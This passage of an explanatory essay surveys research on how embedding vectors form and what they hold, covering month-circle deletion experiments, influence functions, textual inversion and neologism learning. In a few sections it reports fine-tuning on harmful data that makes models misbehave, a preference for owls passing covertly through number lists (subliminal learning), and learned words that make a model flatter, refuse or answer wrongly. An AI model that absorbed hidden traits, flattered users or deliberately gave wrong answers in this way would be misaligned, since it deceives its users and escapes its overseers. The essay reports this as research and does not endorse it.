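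Karkada and colleagues tried something similar with the circle of months. They took the co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most frequent words on the English Wikipedia and set the value for every pair of months to the level expected by chance. Their abstract describes this as removing sentences, but they edited the table instead. The table then contained no direct information about which months belong together. Vectors of 1,000 numbers calculated from it still placed the months on a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between the months' vectors came close to the erased values.

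Other words supplied the missing information. *Ski* appears more often near *December* than near *August*, while *beach* and *hurricane* appear more often near *August*. *December* and *January* appear near many of the same words, which is enough to give them similar vectors even if they never appear together.

To check this explanation, the team built a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with blanks between the months. The months still came out in the right order, but not when the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number. Words picked at random also helped, though less, so a weak seasonal signal seems to be spread widely through the vocabulary.

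This result depends on compression. Vectors with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce the table exactly, including the blanks. With only 1,000 numbers, they keep the table's strongest patterns, and a few blanks don't erase a pattern that a great many other cells support. Compression makes the vectors an imperfect summary of the text, but here it also offsets the effect of the blanks.

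### Why the deletion has so little effect

Korchinski and colleagues use the same model of independent attributes to explain both the analogies and why they survive deletions. They compare an attribute's eigenvalue with the largest change that a deletion can make.

An eigenvalue comes from a weighted sum along a word's row. If twice as many words have the attribute, the sum has twice as many terms with the same sign, so the eigenvalue doubles. But a deletion alters the same few cells in each row, however long the row is.

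In the four-word example with *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, the royal and male patterns both have eigenvalues of 2.197. Setting the cells for king–queen and man–woman to zero shifts these eigenvalues by 0.288, or 13%, and the analogy is no longer exact. Now suppose that words have ten attributes of the same strength instead of two:

1. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible words, and the eigenvalue of each attribute is 1,024 × ½ × log(1.5/0.5), or about 562.
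2. *King* and *queen* agree on nine attributes and differ in one, so their cell contains 9 × log 1.5 + log 0.5, or about 2.96.
3. Setting that cell to zero can shift no eigenvalue by more than 2.96, which is about 0.5% of 562.

The limit stays at 2.96 even if the deletion covers all 512 pairs of words that differ only in sex. Each word has one such counterpart, so each row loses only one cell.

The argument for the months is similar. The entries in Karkada and colleagues' table lie between −2 and 2, so setting a cell to zero changes it by at most 2. The deletion affects twelve cells in each month's row, including the month's own, so it cannot move any eigenvalue by more than 24. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a change can turn an eigenvector by at most roughly the size of the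 change divided by the gap between its eigenvalue and the others. That ratio shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows, so with a large vocabulary the deletion barely moves the month vectors.

Deleting sentences would be a harsher test than blanking cells. Months would then appear together less often than chance would predict, giving entries of −2 instead of 0, and the deletion would also remove some mentions of skiing and beaches. The effect on the month entries is limited, because no cell can change by more than 4. The effect of losing the other mentions depends on how much seasonal text remains.

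The argument strictly applies only to a vocabulary that grows without limit while the number of dimensions stays fixed. It also covers only attributes that many words share. If just three words share an attribute, its eigenvalue is small, and deleting a few cells could erase the attribute.

### Facts that need many mentions

Facts about particular things are likely to include such fragile attributes. Many words indicate that December is in winter, but few indicate that the star Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how a language model's representation of facts depends on how often they appear in its training data.

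Researchers studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map (one matrix and one fixed offset) that converts the hidden state of the subject into the hidden state from which the model predicts the object. For "Miles Davis plays the", the map should convert the hidden state for *Miles Davis* into the one that predicts *trumpet*. They estimated each map from eight examples, then tested it by using it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model would predict a different object, such as *guitar* for Miles Davis. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits worked.

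The team also searched about two trillion tokens of training text for OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often each subject appeared in the same stretch of text as its object. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the average count for the relation. The correlations with the frequencies of the subjects alone (0.66) and the objects alone (0.59) were lower. Average success passed 90% at these counts:

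| Model | Average co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. The smaller OLMo needed more repetitions than the two larger models, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

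Merullo and colleagues did not delete any training data, so these frequency thresholds are only correlational. Frequent relations tend to involve well-known things such as countries, which the training text also describes in many other ways. Those other descriptions may contribute to the linear map. Some relations also become linear below the threshold.

A model can also give the right answer about a fact without using the linear map. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples. Edits with the linear map worked in only 44% of cases. Repetition therefore seems to matter more for storing a fact in the same form as other facts of its kind than for storing it at all.

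How well the linear map works for a name can also help estimate how often the name occurred in the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to make this estimate. For objects in relations that the statistical model had not seen, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The language model's confidence and accuracy were of little use for the estimates. A statistical model fitted on OLMo also worked on GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

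Individual estimates of a term's frequency can be badly wrong. *Princess Diana* occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method was barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often a particular subject and object occurred together. The hidden states seem to reflect roughly how much text there was about something, but not how many sentences stated a given fact.

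### Rare words and repeated runs

In the extreme case, a token never appears in the training text. This can happen if developers choose the list of tokens using one collection of text and train the model on another. Under word2vec's update rule, the input vector of such a token keeps its random starting values because the token is never the centre word. With the full softmax, however, its output vector still changes at every step, in response to text made up entirely of other tokens.

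A language model with separate input and output tables should behave similarly. If it uses one table for both, updates from the output side also change the vector that the model looks up. In either case, that vector contains no evidence of how people use the token. The vector of a token that appears only a few times contains little more, because a few small updates may not move it far from its random starting point.

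The vectors of more common words also start from random numbers, so their final positions may depend partly on chance. Comparing the numbers directly between runs doesn't show how much, because two equally good runs may differ by a rotation. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (Lee, 2019) instead measured what share of a term's ten nearest neighbours were the same in three runs of word2vec on 348,566 medical abstracts. The study covered 25,491 medical terms, all of which occurred at least five times.

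Most terms with more than 1,000 occurrences kept over half of their neighbours. For terms with fewer than 100 occurrences, the share ranged from none to all. *Anaesthesia procedure* occurred 10,377 times and *knee joint operation* only 32 times, yet both had a stability of 0.8. Across all terms, the correlation between frequency and stability was only about 0.2. Frequency clearly doesn't fully explain stability, but rare terms vary too widely to support the abstract's claim that they are as stable as common ones.

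Lee proposes that stability also depends on how noisy a term's contexts are, and measures this by how evenly the term's occurrences are spread over the different words around it. The knee operation presumably appears among the same few words each time, so its 32 occurrences push its vector in much the same direction. Scattered contexts push a term's vector in many directions, which leaves more of its final position to chance. Noisiness correlated moderately with stability, for both ordinary words and medical terms. A small amount of consistent text can therefore give a word more stable nearest neighbours than a large amount of inconsistent text.

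### Tracing a property back to documents

Deletion experiments test one guess at a time, and nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Let *q* be some measurable property of the trained network, and *z* one training example. The estimate of how *q* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training is

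influence of *z* on *q* = −(gradient of *q*) · *H*⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on *z*)

The gradient of the loss measures how the error on *z* changes with each weight. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the total loss curves, and multiplying by its inverse reduces movement in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. With the minus sign, this gives the estimated shift in the weights. The dot product with the gradient of *q* converts that shift into a change in *q*. For large models, the inverse is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

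In 2019, Brunet and colleagues used influence functions to find the documents behind a bias in word vectors from GloVe, another method that learns from co-occurrence. In language models, *q* has usually been the model's error on one particular answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that using this error tends to find examples with similar wording rather than similar meaning. They instead take *q* to be how far a hidden state extends along the direction for a concept.

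Kowal and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Half the examples in each dataset were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed those with the highest scores and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Another language model then rated its answers as substantially less evil. A cruder method, which ignores the Hessian and measures how far each training example's hidden state already extends along the direction, often worked about as well as standard influence functions. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

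This identifies the examples that push a model along a direction chosen in advance, but not which parts of the original training text gave the model that direction.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) come closer to that question, though for a mechanism instead of a concept. They studied induction heads, parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If *A* was followed by *B* earlier in the text, an induction head makes *B* more probable after the next *A*. In small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they calculated which training samples most influenced these heads while the heads were forming. They then repeated that part of the training with up to 10% of the samples removed.

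Removing the most influential samples delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. Repeating the influential samples made the heads form sooner. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of garbage characters. But the models eventually reached similar scores with or without them, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads' formation is a "collective property" of the training data, and that particular samples affect how quickly it happens.

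This resembles the result for the months. Repeated patterns occur throughout ordinary text, so other samples can replace the missing ones. It is less certain whether the directions for concepts form in the same way, since Chen and colleagues report only preliminary, qualitative results on such features.

### Tokens that move together

Text about one token can also affect another token through the output layer, even if the two are unrelated. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its hidden state with the token's output vector. Suppose the output vector for *owl* is (1, 0) and the one for some number is (0.3, 0.95). If training moves the hidden state by (0.5, 0) to make *owl* more likely, the score for *owl* rises by 0.5 and the score for the number by 0.15.

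Some overlap between token vectors is unavoidable because language models have far more tokens than dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions, for example, has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions. Researchers call the resulting link between tokens "token entanglement."

Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and asked it for lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This effect is known as subliminal learning, and in 2025 Zur and colleagues proposed entanglement between tokens as an explanation. If certain numbers are entangled with *owl*, training on those numbers might also make *owl* more likely.

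The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told Llama models that they loved a particular number and then asked for their favourite animal. For 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens, he compared the answers with the similarity between the animals' and numbers' output vectors. The average correlation was only 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In two small Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens, he found no positive relationship when he scored the whole number.

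Velmurugan did not change any weights, so his results show the effect of a prompt, not of training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that, during training, a token excluded from the loss can become more probable because tokens with similar output vectors carry the preference. But Schrodi and colleagues, whom Velmurugan cites, argue that subliminal learning does not require entanglement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports a stronger effect from training only the input embeddings than from training only the output layer, which is hard to explain if the output vectors alone cause the effect. Training one token can therefore affect another through entanglement, but this is probably just one of several ways.

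### What "shaped by all the data" means

All the training data shapes a vector, in the sense that removing almost any sentence would change some of the numbers slightly. But a change in the numbers is a poor test of whether a piece of text mattered, because starting from different random weights would change all of them, and many words would still keep most of their neighbours.

The answer differs for each property of the vector. So much of the vocabulary supports the closeness of *December* to *January* that no small set of sentences is necessary for it. A model's knowledge of one star's constellation, however, may depend on a few dozen passages. The same vector can have both kinds of property, since *December* is also the month of particular battles and birthdays that the text mentions only a few times.

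Influence functions estimate how much each training document affects a quantity *q*, which must be specified first. There is therefore no single list of the documents behind the vector for *tea*. The documents that most affect its closeness to *coffee* might be mostly different from those that most affect its association with China.

Deleting every training sentence that states an association may remove it from the model if the association is rare and little of the remaining text implies it. If the association involves a widely shared attribute, such as sex or season, the model can still learn it from the remaining text.

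## How can one vector produce many instances of a concept?

However much text shaped it, the vector for *cat* is a single list of numbers, yet an image generator can use it to draw cats of every colour and in any pose. The vector does not contain those cats. The network makes each picture from three things: the concept vector, a source of variation and its own weights. The variation comes from random numbers, from the rest of the prompt, or from both. As a formula,

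output = *G*(*v*, *p*, *z*, *θ*)

where *v* is the concept vector, *p* the rest of the prompt, *z* the random numbers and *θ* the weights of the network *G*. If all four stay the same, so does the output. If only *z* changes, the outputs differ but stay within a range that *v*, *p* and *θ* determine together.

Take an invented network that does nothing but choose an animal's body length. Let the vector for *cat* be (1, 0) and the one for *dog* be (0, 1), and let the network calculate

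length in cm = (46 × first number + 70 × second number) + *z* × (4 × first number + 20 × second number)

When *z* is −1, 0 and 1.5, the cats are 42, 46 and 52 cm long and the dogs are 50, 70 and 100 cm long. The averages (46 and 70) and the spreads (4 and 20) are all weights. The vector (1, 0) doesn't contain the usual length of a cat or the fact that cats vary less than dogs. With other weights, the same vector could represent a different concept, such as a teapot.

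An embedding vector is too small to store all the pictures that a generator can make from it. A vector of 768 numbers, a common size, takes up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, or about 1.5 kilobytes, which may be enough to store a passage of text. One uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up 196,608 bytes, which is 128 times as much. Compression would shrink the picture, but the generator can keep making new ones for as long as it receives new random numbers, while the vector stays the same size.

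### A new word from a few photographs

Normally a word's vector and the rest of the network are trained together, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) separated the two with a method they called textual inversion. They froze the 1.4 billion weights of a trained image generator and trained one new word vector on three to five photographs of a particular thing, such as someone's teapot or toy. Since nothing else changed, whatever distinguishes the generator's pictures of this teapot from its pictures of teapots in general must come from the new vector.

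The generator is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During its original training, a program adds random noise to compressed pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. Different starting noise produces a different picture, even with the same caption.

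Textual inversion reuses this procedure. The new word can be any unused string, say *zib*. Its vector starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description of the object, such as *cat* or *sculpture*. Each of 5,000 training steps then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a photograph from the set and adds a random amount of noise to it.
2. It puts the new word into a neutral caption, such as "a photo of a zib" or "a rendition of a zib".
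3. The frozen network predicts the noise.
4. Back-propagation adjusts the numbers in the new vector and nothing else.

The loss is the original one, now as a function of the new vector alone:

loss(*v*) = average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*(*v*))‖²

Here *ε* is the noise that the program added, *ε̂* is the network's prediction of that noise, *x*ₜ is the photograph at noise level *t*, and *c*(*v*) is the text encoder's output for a caption containing *v*. The text encoder is the part of the generator that processes captions. The double bars denote length. Because the photograph, caption and noise keep changing, a vector that encoded the details of one photograph would work badly for the others. The best vector should mostly capture what the photographs have in common.

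The generator could then draw the object in new scenes and styles, such as on a beach or as an oil painting. It could draw one learned bowl holding food, and a Furby toy kept its bird-like head when a prompt changed its colours. The photographs determine what this bowl looks like, but the weights most likely already linked bowls to food after training on 400 million captioned pictures.

A vector also influences how much the instances vary. The original generator's pictures of a doctor showed little variety in gender and ethnicity. Gal and colleagues trained a vector for a replacement word on a small, more diverse set of pictures, and the doctors in the new pictures were visibly more diverse, though the evidence is sample pictures rather than measurements.

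Most pictures in the main part of the paper were also selected by hand as the best of 16 attempts. The measurements avoid this problem and rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into comparable vectors. To measure likeness, the researchers generated 64 pictures per object and calculated the average cosine similarity between their vectors and those of the photographs. To measure editability, they generated pictures from prompts such as "Elmo holding a zib" and compared them with the prompt minus the new word.

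Pictures made with the learned words scored about as high on likeness as random real photographs from the training set. These scores overstate the likeness because CLIP is not very sensitive to exact shape, and Gal and colleagues acknowledge that their method often captures the gist of an object but misses its precise form. They also asked people to describe each object in up to 30 words so that an artist could recreate it. Prompts with these descriptions produced poorer likenesses than the single learned vector, and the pictures followed the rest of the prompt less closely.

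### The trade-off between likeness and editability

The more closely a learned word reproduced the photographs, the less well it combined with other words. Raising the learning rate improved the likeness but made the word harder to combine with others, and lowering it did the opposite. A user study with 600 responses on each quality showed a similar trade-off. In a test with one sculpture and up to 25 photographs, about five photographs worked best. Adding more moved the vector away from those of real words, which made the learned word harder to combine with others and barely improved the likeness.

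*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this problem to the length of the learned vectors. Ordinary word vectors in the text encoder it studied have a length of about 0.4, but those from textual inversion often exceed 20. Each layer of such an encoder rescales its input to a standard size, calculates an update from the result and adds the update to the unscaled vector, so the size of the update is limited however long the vector is. An update of length 1, perpendicular to the vector, would turn a vector of length 0.4 by 68 degrees but one of length 20 by only 3 degrees. The long vector passes through the encoder almost unchanged, so the surrounding words have little effect on it.

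Rescaling also obscures the word's position in the sentence. The encoder adds a short position vector to the word vector, and the longer the word vector is, the smaller the position vector's share of the sum. A classifier could identify the position of ordinary words from the rescaled input with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy was close to zero for words from textual inversion.

Kim and colleagues therefore fixed the length at the vocabulary's average and trained only the direction. They also added a weak pull towards the ordinary word for the object's class, such as *dog*. With SDXL, a widely used image generator, the average scores were:

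| Method | Likeness | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| Textual inversion, vector shortened afterwards | 0.243 | 0.466 |
| Direction only, no pull | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Direction only, weak pull (the proposed method) | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Direction only, strong pull | 0.278 | 0.688 |

Fixing the length greatly improves the match to the prompt and reduces likeness only slightly. But strengthening the pull towards the ordinary word still raises one score while lowering the other, so excessive length is only part of the cause. The results are better on SANA, a newer generator. With its smaller version, the match to the prompt rose from 0.621 to 0.744 while likeness stayed at 0.48.

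The second row of the table complicates the paper's claim that direction carries most of the meaning. Shortening a trained vector without changing its direction reduced likeness by more than half. Training had found values that worked at one particular length, and the network responded differently when that length changed.

A network also responds to vectors that don't correspond to any word or photograph. In the toy example, (0.5, 0.5) would give animals about 58 cm long. Kim and colleagues moved step by step from the direction for a dog to the direction for a teapot, and the pictures in between showed teapots with varying amounts of the dog's features. Nobody had trained a vector for such an object, so the weights must determine what these intermediate vectors produce.

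### One vector for each stage

Gal and colleagues tested whether more vectors would improve the likeness by using two and three new words per object instead of one. They found no clear gain in likeness, and editability became considerably worse.

Later methods instead vary the vector during generation. In *Multiresolution Textual Inversion*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) train a separate vector for each range of noise levels. When a picture of a cat is only slightly noisy, the network can already identify the cat from the picture, so text about details such as fur is most useful. When the picture is almost pure noise, the network needs text that specifies the object and its colours.

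Daras and Dimakis's main example is a version of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* that the artist Jane Perkins made from buttons and other small objects. When they used the vector for the lowest noise level throughout, the generator produced only buttons. The vectors for high noise levels preserved little more than the rough outline and colours. They also combined levels from different concepts to draw a dog made of small plastic objects. These results are only sample pictures, and they left measurements for future work.

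P+ (2023) goes further by using a separate vector for each layer of the image generator, and NeTI (2023) calculates one for each combination of layer and noise level. Kim and colleagues object that these schemes need much more computation.

These methods suggest that the single vector of textual inversion is a compromise, because the network uses different information about the same teapot at different stages and one vector has to supply all of it. The more detailed schemes replace that vector with a schedule of vectors. The schedule depends even more on the particular generator, since a vector for "layer 7 at high noise" has no obvious use in a network without such a layer.

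### New words for a language model

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes a similar method for language models, called neologism learning. The method adds a new word to a frozen model and trains only that word's vector. If a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In a language model, randomness enters when a program samples the next token from the model's probabilities, but this does not guarantee much variety. When the researchers asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number was only about 20%, whereas uniform guessing reaches 69% after ten. They then trained a word's vector on examples in which each answer differs from the previous ones. With this word in the prompt, the guesses became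 much more varied. Here too, the vector affected the range of instances as well as their typical content.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with about four billion weights. For each concept, they had a stronger model answer each of 700 questions three times with an instruction such as "Answer in a single sentence", which gave 2,100 examples. They replaced the instruction in the training prompts with "Give me a [new word] answer". Training then made these answers more probable relative to Gemma's usual ones.

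They tested each word on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the examples it closed:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

| Concept | Measure | Usual answers | Examples | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 36% |
| Short answer | words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 105% |
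| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% |
| Flattery | rating from 1 to 10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% |
| Refusal | rating from 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | rating from 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% |

The average is 92%, or 101% without the long answers. Another language model gave the ratings in the last three rows.

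The poor result on long answers may be due to Gemma being bad at writing at such length, rather than to the vector. A paragraph of English demanding exhaustive detail, used in place of the new word, closed only 39% of the gap. The training objective matters too. With a simpler one that only raised the probability of the examples, the word for long answers closed just 4% of the gap, and the average over all seven words was 70%. However, a model can sometimes do more than English instructions get it to do. In the earlier position paper, a Gemma model never met the requested length ranges of 400 to 600 and 600 to 1,000 words when the request was in ordinary English, but often did with a learned word.

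The method also worked for topics, such as islands or payments, that the model had to include in its answers. On four of five topics, the new word scored about as well as a full description of the topic. Another concept has no everyday name. It covers answers that get a higher probability from Gemini, a stronger model, than a reference answer does. With the new word, the model produced such answers for 67% of questions, compared with 28% when the prompt included five examples instead.

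### Combining new words with old ones

A vector that works perfectly in the sentence used in training may not work like a normal word, which can also be used in other sentences. When Hewitt and colleagues reworded the requests for five of the seven concepts, the average score fell from 101% to 75%. When a request contained two new words, the score was 52%. Training with a variety of sentences raised these scores to 96% and 76%.

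As in textual inversion, some of the learned vectors became unusually long. A penalty on length raised the score for reworded requests further, to 105%, but the score for pairs of new words fell back to 54%, so controlling length does not seem to solve the problem in general.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, had similar trouble with pairs of words. They trained one word for short answers and another for child-friendly answers on Mistral 7B. Used alone, the short-answer word closed 95.5% of the gap and the child-friendly word closed 69.2%. Used together, they closed 84.5% of the gap for length but only 23.4% for child-friendliness. Ordinary modifiers worked better, at least in one example about language technology. Putting "not" before the child-friendly word made the answer more technical, and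 "anti-" made it more technical still.

### Asking the model what its new word means

The training examples never describe the new word, so if a model can explain it, the explanation must come from how the frozen weights process the vector. Hewitt and colleagues call such explanations self-verbalisations. For example, Gemma described answers of the "wrong answer" type as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

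A model can also make up an explanation, so they devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They put the explanation into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. For the fullest version, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, almost as much as the words themselves did.

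This figure probably overstates what Gemma can report about its new words. The replies that Gemini condensed often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it, so Gemini could have inferred the behaviour even if Gemma could not report it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", where Gemini may have inferred the meaning from all the "likes" in Gemma's replies.

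Single-word synonyms are a stricter test, and they did much worse. The most common synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39%. Many synonyms also resemble the word whose vector training started from. The vector for short answers started from *accurate*, and Gemma's synonyms for it included *exact*, *precise* and *accurate* itself. The vector for frequent use of "like" started from *single*, and its synonyms were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated* and *single*. Training apparently gave these vectors a new effect on the style of the answers, but when asked what they meant, Gemma still gave the original word or similar ones.

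A few synonyms were odd but effective. In an informal experiment, Gemma listed *lack* as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers followed questions with "Give me a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. They call such words machine-only synonyms because the words affect a model in a way that people would not expect. *Record*, another odd synonym Gemma listed, had almost no effect, leaving the average at 42.8 sentences.

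The explanation that Gemma generated with *lack* falsely described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". So an explanation can be wrong about a word and still contain something that reproduces the word's effect.

*Lack* also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini received only the English word, which it looks up in its own table of vectors, and not the vector that Gemma had learned. Both models come from Google, so similar training data may explain why the word affects both in the same way.

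### How much the network contributes

Park and colleagues also compared their new words with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. The new word had 4,096 trainable numbers and LoRA had 3,407,872, or 832 times as many. Both used the same examples and training settings.

| Method | Short answers: gap closed | Child-friendly answers: gap closed |
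|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Instruction in plain English | 94.8% | 85.7% |

The negative figure is misleading because some of the LoRA model's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Measured by the median answer, LoRA closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues did not search for the best LoRA settings and describe the comparison as limited, so it doesn't show that one vector is generally better than LoRA.

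The last row is more informative because it shows that a plain English sentence did about as well as the new word for short answers and better for child-friendly ones. Mistral could evidently write both kinds of answer before anyone trained the new words. The 4,096 numbers only had to trigger an ability the frozen weights already had, so they did not have to contain instructions for writing a short answer about brain cells or tiramisu.

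### Vectors that work without the usual neighbours

Researchers were training single vectors in frozen networks long before textual inversion. In 1993, Rumelhart and Todd taught a small network about a new input by training only the weights that led out of it. Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, applied the idea to a recurrent network, a common kind of language model before the transformer. They removed every sentence containing certain words from its training text. They then froze everything in the trained network except the input and output vectors of a missing word, and trained these on up to ten sentences containing it. They mixed in old sentences without the word to stop the network from predicting it everywhere.

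They tried this with 100 words and tested each on ten further sentences. On average, the network predicted these sentences about as well as one that had seen the words throughout its training. For four words, they also traced the source of the improvement, which was mostly the output vector. The network had become better at predicting the new word, but not much better at using it to predict the words that follow. Textual inversion and neologism learning depend on the input vector, so the 2017 result is evidence for a somewhat different ability.

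Lampinen and McClelland then compared the new output vectors with those from full training. For each word, they calculated the dot products of its vector with the vectors of all other words. If two training runs give a word the same relations to the rest of the vocabulary, these lists of dot products should correlate strongly. Correlations between separate runs of full training were above 0.9. The lists for the quickly learned vectors were mostly uncorrelated with those from full training, even though the vectors worked about as well. Different runs on the same ten sentences had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so the quickly learned lists were not random. The lack of surrounding text for the new sentences may explain part of the difference from full training.

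This matters because the claim that vectors are self-contained depends on their relations to one another. Here, a word's vector could have nearly the right effect even if its relations to other vectors were quite different from those ordinary training would produce.

The loss function in textual inversion supports the same conclusion. It depends on the network's prediction *ε̂*, which depends on the frozen weights, so the vector that minimizes it is the best only for those weights. With other weights, the same photographs would generally produce a different vector. Success therefore shows that the vector works in this network, and finding out whether it is useful in another would require testing it there.

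With everything else frozen, the vector still has to supply all the information that distinguishes someone's teapot from other teapots. It does this by selecting among things the network can already produce, so if the network lacks the relevant knowledge, there may be nothing suitable to select. Lampinen and McClelland therefore expected their method to have difficulty with a German word in a model that had only seen English.

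## How much can a single vector hold?

A learned word for a teapot has to hold only what distinguishes that teapot from others, which may be far less than the vector has room for. Counting bits gives an upper limit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, an input vector has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that makes 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and it takes just under 17 bits to pick out one of them (2^17 is 131,072). If every possible sequence of a given length is to have its own vector, the length can be at most

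(4,096 × 16) / log₂(128,256) ≈ 3,860 tokens

Like the earlier storage count for pictures, this one assumes nothing about the content, so it covers every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Prose is partly predictable, and if the model decoding the vector predicts it well, the vector only has to supply the information the model can't predict. If that came to 3 bits per token, the same vector could specify about 21,800 tokens. The limit for real text therefore depends on both the vector's size and the model that decodes it.

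### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how close real models come to this limit. They froze the language model and put a separate trainable vector in front of each text. They then trained this vector for up to 5,000 steps to make each token of the text more probable, given the vector and the tokens before it. The longest texts took 10 to 20 minutes each on a powerful graphics processor.

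A text length counted as within a model's capacity if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. For book prose, this accuracy was averaged over 50 texts. The random texts were made of words picked from a list of 100,000.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 |
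| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

The test is slightly lenient because the model received the correct preceding tokens at each position, even if it had just made a mistake. An accuracy of 99% also allows up to 15 errors in 1,568 tokens.

Three of these models have vectors of the same size, but their capacities for prose range from 160 to 512 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from the quality of the original training, since the older models did worse. Mamba-1.4B, which is not a transformer, also reached 512 tokens with a vector of that size.

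Llama-3.1-8B stored about twice as much prose as random words because it can predict many of the tokens in prose without the vector. The vector's own contribution is the amount by which it lowers cross-entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the text to someone who already has the model's predictions. That amount was about 4,900 bits for prose and 4,500 for random words, or roughly 7% of the 65,536 bits available. Measured this way, each model had a roughly constant capacity. The model perfectly reproduced any text whose cross-entropy was below that capacity. For texts above it, the vector still removed about the same number of bits, and the rest remained as errors.

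Capacities were almost the same for fan fiction published after October 2024, so memorisation of books doesn't explain the result. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

### Why storing a text differs from representing a concept

In textual inversion, the best vector captured what several photographs had in common. Here the text was the same at every step. The vector only had to produce that one sequence, and it could do so without resembling the vectors of similar texts or combining with other words.

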